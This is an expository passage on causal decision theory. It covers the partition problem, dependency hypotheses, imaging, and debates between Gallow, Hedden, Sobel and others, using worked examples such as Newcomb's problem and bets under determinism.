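The causal theorist rejects the accuracy table because the agent's act helps determine which of its columns she is in. A theory that weights columns by their unconditional probabilities therefore has to specify which columns it allows. This is the partition problem, and it arises for the formula

the sum, over all states S, of P(S) × V(A & S)

where V(A & S) is the evidential expected utility of doing A given that S holds. If A and S together settle the outcome, this is just the utility in the cell.

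David Lewis noticed that the formula can go badly wrong. Suppose the columns are "things turn out well", worth 10, and "things turn out badly", worth 0. A good result is worth 10 whichever act it goes with, so every row has the same entries and all the acts tie. More generally, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when every world in a state has the same utility, the state's utility doesn't reflect what the act contributes.

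Gibbard and Harper avoid the problem by summing over outcomes instead of states. They put the causal information in the probabilities of counterfactuals. Skyrms and Lewis keep the unconditional probabilities of states and put the causal information in the states themselves.

### Skyrms's and Lewis's states

Skyrms separates the factors that the agent's act may influence from those it may not. Let each K be a full specification of the relevant factors outside her influence, and let each C be a possible consequence. The *K-expectation* of an act is

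the sum, over all K, of P(K) × [the sum, over all C, of P(C | A & K) × u(C & A & K)]

The inner sum is an ordinary evidential calculation, done separately for each K. The outer sum uses P(K) instead of P(K | A), so it leaves out any evidence the act provides about K.

Armendt (1986), in *A Foundation for Causal Decision Theory*, applies this to a smoker who believes that a gene disposes people both to smoke and to get cancer, and that smoking itself is harmless. On Armendt's figures, cancer lowers utility by 1,000 units and has a probability of 0.74 if he smokes and 0.26 if he refrains, so V is about 478 higher for refraining. But once we hold the gene fixed, smoking makes no difference to the risk, which is 0.845 with the gene and 0.155 without it. The only remaining difference is the pleasure of the cigarette, which puts smoking ahead by 1.8 whatever probability he gives to having the gene.

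Lewis's states are *dependency hypotheses*. Each one spells out, as fully as possible, which of the things that matter to the agent depend causally on her present act, which do not, and in what way. His formula is

the sum, over all K, of P(K) × V(A & K)

Expanding V(A & K) over the possible consequences turns Lewis's formula into Skyrms's, but their states are about different things. One of Skyrms's states could be "I have the gene", while the corresponding hypothesis for Lewis would be something like "my risk of cancer would be 0.845 whether or not I smoked".

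A matrix that satisfies the outcome condition and counterfactual independence is a simple case of this kind of calculation. Its states are outside the agent's influence, and each act and state together entail one outcome, which therefore has probability 1 given both. The inner sum then reduces to the utility in the cell, and the whole formula reduces to the matrix sum.

The states in such a matrix need not be dependency hypotheses themselves. If there is always a fact about which outcome each act would have, we can read a dependency hypothesis as a conjunction of counterfactuals, one for each act. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* calls this reading natural and Lewisian. The student's three columns are hypotheses of this kind. In the egg example, "the egg is good" entails one such conjunction and "the egg is rotten" entails another. If two columns entail the same conjunction, they have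 the same outcomes in every row, so merging them leaves the matrix sum unchanged. The counterfactual outcome condition therefore amounts to requiring that each column lie within a single dependency hypothesis and that its cells contain the outcomes that hypothesis assigns to the acts.

### Why the formulas agree

Lewis proved in 1981 that his formula and Gibbard and Harper's can coincide, and *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* gives a version of the proof with explicit assumptions. This version assumes that there is a fact about which outcome each act would have, and that each outcome settles everything the agent cares about and is equivalent to the conjunction of an act and a state. It also assumes that dependency hypotheses are conjunctions of counterfactuals about outcomes, as above, and that "if A were done, S would have a chance of 1" is the same proposition as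 A □→ S.

The proof then goes as follows:

1. A □→ S is true exactly when one of the dependency hypotheses that include it is true. So P(A □→ S) is the sum of P(K) over those hypotheses.
2. If K includes A □→ S, then A and K entail S by modus ponens, and P(S | A & K) is 1. If K does not include it, K says that A would lead to some other state, and P(S | A & K) is 0.
3. P(A □→ S) is therefore the sum, over all K, of P(K) × P(S | A & K).
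4. Multiply both sides by V(A & S) and add up over the states. The left side is now U(A). On the right, V(A & S) equals V(A & S & K), because the outcome already settles everything that matters, so the terms for each K add up to P(K) × V(A & K).

Lewis rejected the assumption that there is always a fact about which outcome an act would have. Gallow shows what happens to U without it. Suppose someone offers you, for $100, a bet that pays $1 if a coin lands heads. If you take the bet, you will lose either $99 or $100. But suppose it is indeterminate how the bet would turn out, so that "if you took it, you would lose $99" and "if you took it, you would lose $100" are both false in every possible world. Both then have probability zero, so U for taking the bet is zero, the same as for declining it. The theory therefore permits you to take a bet that is certain to lose you at least $99.

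Lewis's remedy was to use counterfactuals about chances. Even if there is no fact about how the coin would land, there may be a fact that each loss would have a chance of 0.5. The bet is then worth −99.50. A dependency hypothesis now specifies what the chances would be if the agent did each act, and an agent who is unsure of the chances averages over the hypotheses. In Armendt's example, the agent knows that a coin is biased 2 to 1 but thinks it equally likely to favor heads or tails. The bet would be worth about −99.33 if the coin favored heads and −99.67 if it favored tails, so it is worth −99.50 overall. The agent's table lists the bet's expected value under each hypothesis instead of an outcome, so it does not satisfy the outcome condition.

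### How finely to divide the states

Gallow also proves that certain refinements of a partition make no difference. A partition is chance-determining if each act and state are compatible and together fix the chances at the moment of choice. It is admissible if the agent's probabilities, given an act and a state, equal those chances. Suppose two partitions have both properties, and every state k in the finer one lies within some state K in the coarser one. Every world where an act A and k hold is a world where A and K hold, so the chances are the same, and by admissibility so are the agent's probabilities. V(A & k) therefore equals V(A & K). Since the probabilities of the finer states within K add up to P(K), the two partitions give A the same total.

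This is why Skyrms and Lewis can agree even if one's states hold more fixed than the other's. Skyrms reached the same conclusion differently. He took the probability of a counterfactual to be the chance of its consequent given the act and the factors outside the agent's influence, averaged over the possibilities for those factors. This analysis allowed him to accept both Gibbard and Harper's theory and Lewis's.

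The admissibility requirement is essential. Suppose the student knows that her chance of passing is 0.8 if she studies and 0.3 if she does not. Then only one dependency hypothesis exists, and it gives the usual values of 8 and 4. She could split it into "I will pass" and "I will not pass" without changing the chances at the moment of choice. But given that she studies and will pass, her probability of passing is 1, while the chance is 0.8. The finer partition is therefore not admissible, and using it would bring back the bad argument against studying.

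### Allowing any partition

One can change what goes in the cells instead of restricting the columns. Howard Sobel published two theorems about partitions in 1989 and developed them further in *Analyses Of Expected Utilities in A Causal Decision Theory* (1991). One theorem uses the utility of an act *in conjunction with* a circumstance and holds only for partitions of a certain kind. The other uses the utility of the act *conditional on* the circumstance and holds for every partition. Sobel considered the restricted theorem more useful for applications such as Newcomb's problem, and he thought the unrestricted one had considerable theoretical importance.

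For the student, not studying in conjunction with passing is worth 11. Not studying conditional on passing is worth less, because the conditional utility also covers worlds where she will pass only because she is going to study, and in those worlds not studying would lead to failure.

When each act would lead to a definite world, we can correct the student's pass/fail table the way we corrected her easy/hard table, by taking the conditional utilities to be the same kind of averages.

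Suppose, for example, that the student is equally likely to study whichever kind of student she is. The pass/fail table then becomes:

| | She will pass (0.55) | She will not pass (0.45) |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 10 | 5.56 |
| Do not study | 6.45 | 1 |

The matrix sums are 8 and 4, as they should be. If the agent in Newcomb's problem is equally likely to take one box or both, each one-box cell in the accuracy table becomes 500,000 and each two-box cell becomes 501,000.

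Sobel and James Joyce also allowed for cases where an act's outcome would be a matter of chance. To evaluate an act A, they used *imaging*, which spreads the probability of each world over worlds where the agent does A, according to what might have happened if she had done A. The act's utility is then the expected utility of a world under the new distribution. Conditioning on A, by contrast, discards the worlds where she does something else and scales up the probabilities of the rest. In Newcomb's problem, with a 90 per cent reliable predictor and an agent equally likely to do either act, conditioning on taking one box raises the probability that the opaque box contains the million from 0.5 to 0.9. Imaging moves the probability of each two-box world to a one-box world with the same money in the opaque box, so the probability of the million stays at 0.5.

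Gallow proves that imaging gives the same values as Lewis's formula if the images match the chances there would be and the agent has no evidence about the future that should override those chances. But imaging can be used even where there are no such chances. Joyce asks what the chance is that a child you never have would grow up to be a dentist, and he thinks there is no answer. He requires only that the imaged probability of an event be at least its expected chance, and at most one minus the expected chance that it does not occur. If you are certain that there are no such chances, these limits are 0 and 1, so they do not constrain the imaged probability.

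The formula works only if A □→ B is the ordinary counterfactual, and Sobel's own account of the conditional may require more. Schwarz explains in *Sobel's strictly causal decision theory* that when B is actually false, Sobel counts A □→ B as true only if B would be a causal consequence of A. If this condition is no stronger than the ordinary counterfactual, the causal clause is redundant. If it is stronger, it leaves out some of the worlds that A would lead to, so the weights add up to less than one and the act's expected utility is too close to zero. For an agent who cares only about doing A and gives it a value of 1, doing A could then have an expected utility below 1.

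### Does this only move the causal judgment?

A contributor to *Decision theory and partition dependence* suspects that partition invariance is cosmetic. Causal decision theory requires a judgment about what the act can affect, and a theorist who does not make it when choosing states must make it when assigning probabilities to conditionals. The notation in *Decision and foreknowledge* illustrates this by writing an act's utility as the product of the agent's credences in worlds, a matrix specifying which worlds the act would lead to, and the desirabilities of worlds. This notation does not use the columns of a decision table, but its matrix contains the causal judgments.

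Gibbard also suggests how to translate between the two approaches. Given a partition of causally unaffected states, one can define the probability of "if A were done, E would hold" as the average of P(E | A & K), weighted by P(K), which is essentially Skyrms's analysis. In the other direction, an event counts as unaffected if its probability equals the probability that it would hold under each act, and the states are built out of all the unaffected events. Gibbard has no proof that this recovers the original partition, and it may not, because equal probabilities are not enough to identify what is outside the agent's influence. Suppose Newcomb's predictor does no better than a coin toss and each forecast is equally likely. Then "the forecast is correct" counts as unaffected, and so does the forecast itself. Together these two events determine which act the agent chooses, so the resulting "states"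 are incompatible with some of her acts.

So the objection is right that partition invariance does not reduce the causal information the agent needs. But the difference is still substantive, because an invariant formula lets her use whatever columns she has and get the same answer, though she has to work out more complicated entries for the cells.

Ellery Eells raised a related objection to Skyrms's theory in 1982. As Armendt reports it, an agent choosing a K-partition must understand what it is for a state to be outside her influence and for a state to be causally relevant to an outcome. Eells thought this was too much to demand, even in a normative theory. The same objection could be made to the conditions on a decision matrix. They are supposed to help the agent organize her causal knowledge, but she already needs some causal knowledge to tell whether a table satisfies counterfactual independence.

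Armendt replies that a partition has to be right only for the agent's own beliefs and preferences. He therefore looks for the right partition in her preferences, including her preferences under a hypothesis. These differ from preferences for conjunctions. You may be very glad to have medical insurance on the hypothesis that you are in the hospital, but not at all glad to be in the hospital on the hypothesis that you have insurance. Armendt uses such preferences to state sufficient conditions for a partition to be suitable, and finds that they correspond well to Skyrms's causal description.

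This answers the charge that the theory must first define causal influence. It is less helpful to someone drawing up a table, because she can hardly consult a complete ranking of her preferences and may be drawing the table to find out which act to prefer. Still, she can draw it up without knowing the causal facts. If she is unsure whether smoking causes cancer or a gene causes both, she can include each hypothesis in her states, along with the factors that would matter if it were true. She does need causal opinions, but any theory that distinguishes Newcomb's problem from the exam must use those.

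### Must every state be compatible with every act?

Brian Hedden argues in *Counterfactual Decision Theory* (2023) that evaluating acts by counterfactuals differs from causal decision theory and is better. Gallow replies that the founders of causal decision theory all accepted counterfactual versions of it, and that Hedden's examples do not show a difference between the two.

Suppose you want a window broken and someone else's rock is about to break it. If you throw your own rock, it will deflect the other one and break the window itself. Your throw would cause the result you want, but it would be pointless because the window would break anyway. On both theories, you should not throw. Hedden thinks that accepting this verdict means giving up causal decision theory's guiding idea of choosing acts that cause good results. Gallow answers that the relevant causal notion is influence, and you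 have no influence over whether the window breaks.

In another example, you value a walk before dinner for itself. You would also like cake for dessert, but the walk will not affect which dessert you get. Hedden suggests that the causal theory ignores the value of the walk, because no act causes itself. He also worries that dependency hypotheses might specify which act you do, because your act does not causally depend on itself. Gallow replies that Lewis's hypotheses concern how other things depend on your act, and that V(A & K) includes the value of the act. If cake and jello are equally likely, the walk and the cake are worth 2 each, and jello is worth 0, then walking has an expected utility of 3 and staying home has 1.

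The hardest case involves determinism. Let Q be the proposition that the initial state of the universe and the laws of nature together entail that you take bet A. You are almost certain that the laws are deterministic, and you must choose between two bets:

| | Q is true | Q is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | Win $1 | Lose $10 |
| Bet B | Win $10 | Lose $1 |

Hedden treats Q and its negation as dependency hypotheses, since you control neither the initial state nor the laws. Bet B is better in each column, so causal decision theory would forbid bet A. Yet you are almost certain that you will win $1 if you take A, and certain that you will lose $1 if you take B. You cannot win $10, because it is impossible to take B when the initial state and the laws entail that you take A.

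Gallow objects that Lewis required every dependency hypothesis to be compatible with every act. Q is incompatible with B, so V(B & Q) is undefined and there is no dominance. Gallow argues that Skyrms should agree, because a factor outside your influence would stay the same if you took B, and so must be compatible with B. Counterfactual independence requires the same compatibility. If Q is true, B □→ Q must be false, because B and Q cannot both be true. Hedden's table therefore fails the condition, and its matrix sums need not equal U.

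It also doesn't follow that Q is outside your control just because the initial state and the laws each are. Gallow describes a choice between two ways of preparing a pair of photons before they reach a filter. Each photon has a 50 per cent chance of getting through whichever way you choose, but the chance that both get through is 41 per cent if you prepare them one way and 9 per cent the other way. You therefore have some control over the conjunction of the two results, though none over either result separately.

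What the causal theory recommends depends on how we understand the counterfactuals. Some philosophers think that if you had chosen differently, the microscopic details of the distant past would have been slightly different. On their view A would win $1 and B would lose $1, so you should take A. Lewis held the past fixed and allowed a small violation of the actual laws just before the choice. According to Gallow, the laws of the resulting world would not entail your choice, so if you are in fact going to take B, then Q would be false if you took A, and you would lose $10. There are then two dependency hypotheses to consider:

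| | True if you take A | True if you take B |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A would | Win $1 | Lose $10 |
| Bet B would | Lose $1 | Lose $1 |

If p is your probability of taking A, U is 11p − 10 for A and −1 for B. A is better if p is above 9/11, and B is better if p is below it. The advice depends on what you expect to do, but Hedden's theory gives the same advice if it uses the same counterfactuals. As you become certain that you will take A, its U rises to 1, which is also its V. This agrees with the collapse lemma that Fusco discusses.

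The second table raises the compatibility problem again, because the hypothesis on which A would win seems incompatible with taking B. To keep Lewis's V(B & K) defined, Gallow gives a tiny probability to a world in which trillions of your duplicates take A while you take B. Gibbard and Harper's formula does not need this assumption, because it never conditions on B together with the hypothesis. It uses the probability that B would lose $1, which is 1.

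Requiring compatibility does not resolve every case of this kind. In Arif Ahmed's version, you bet on whether the initial state and the *actual* laws entail that you take A. You could take B even if this proposition were true, provided that the actual laws were violated. If we hold the past fixed as Lewis did, the proposition is a legitimate state, and B dominates A. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment proposes evaluating each act on the assumption that it is compatible with all the facts it does not causally affect. If those facts include the initial state and deterministic laws, we evaluate A on the assumption that they entail A, and B on the assumption that they do not. A then wins $1 and B loses $1, so A is the better bet. Gallow has defended a theory on which neither the past nor the laws would have been different if you had chosen otherwise, but *Gallow on causal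 counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* finds it unconvincing.
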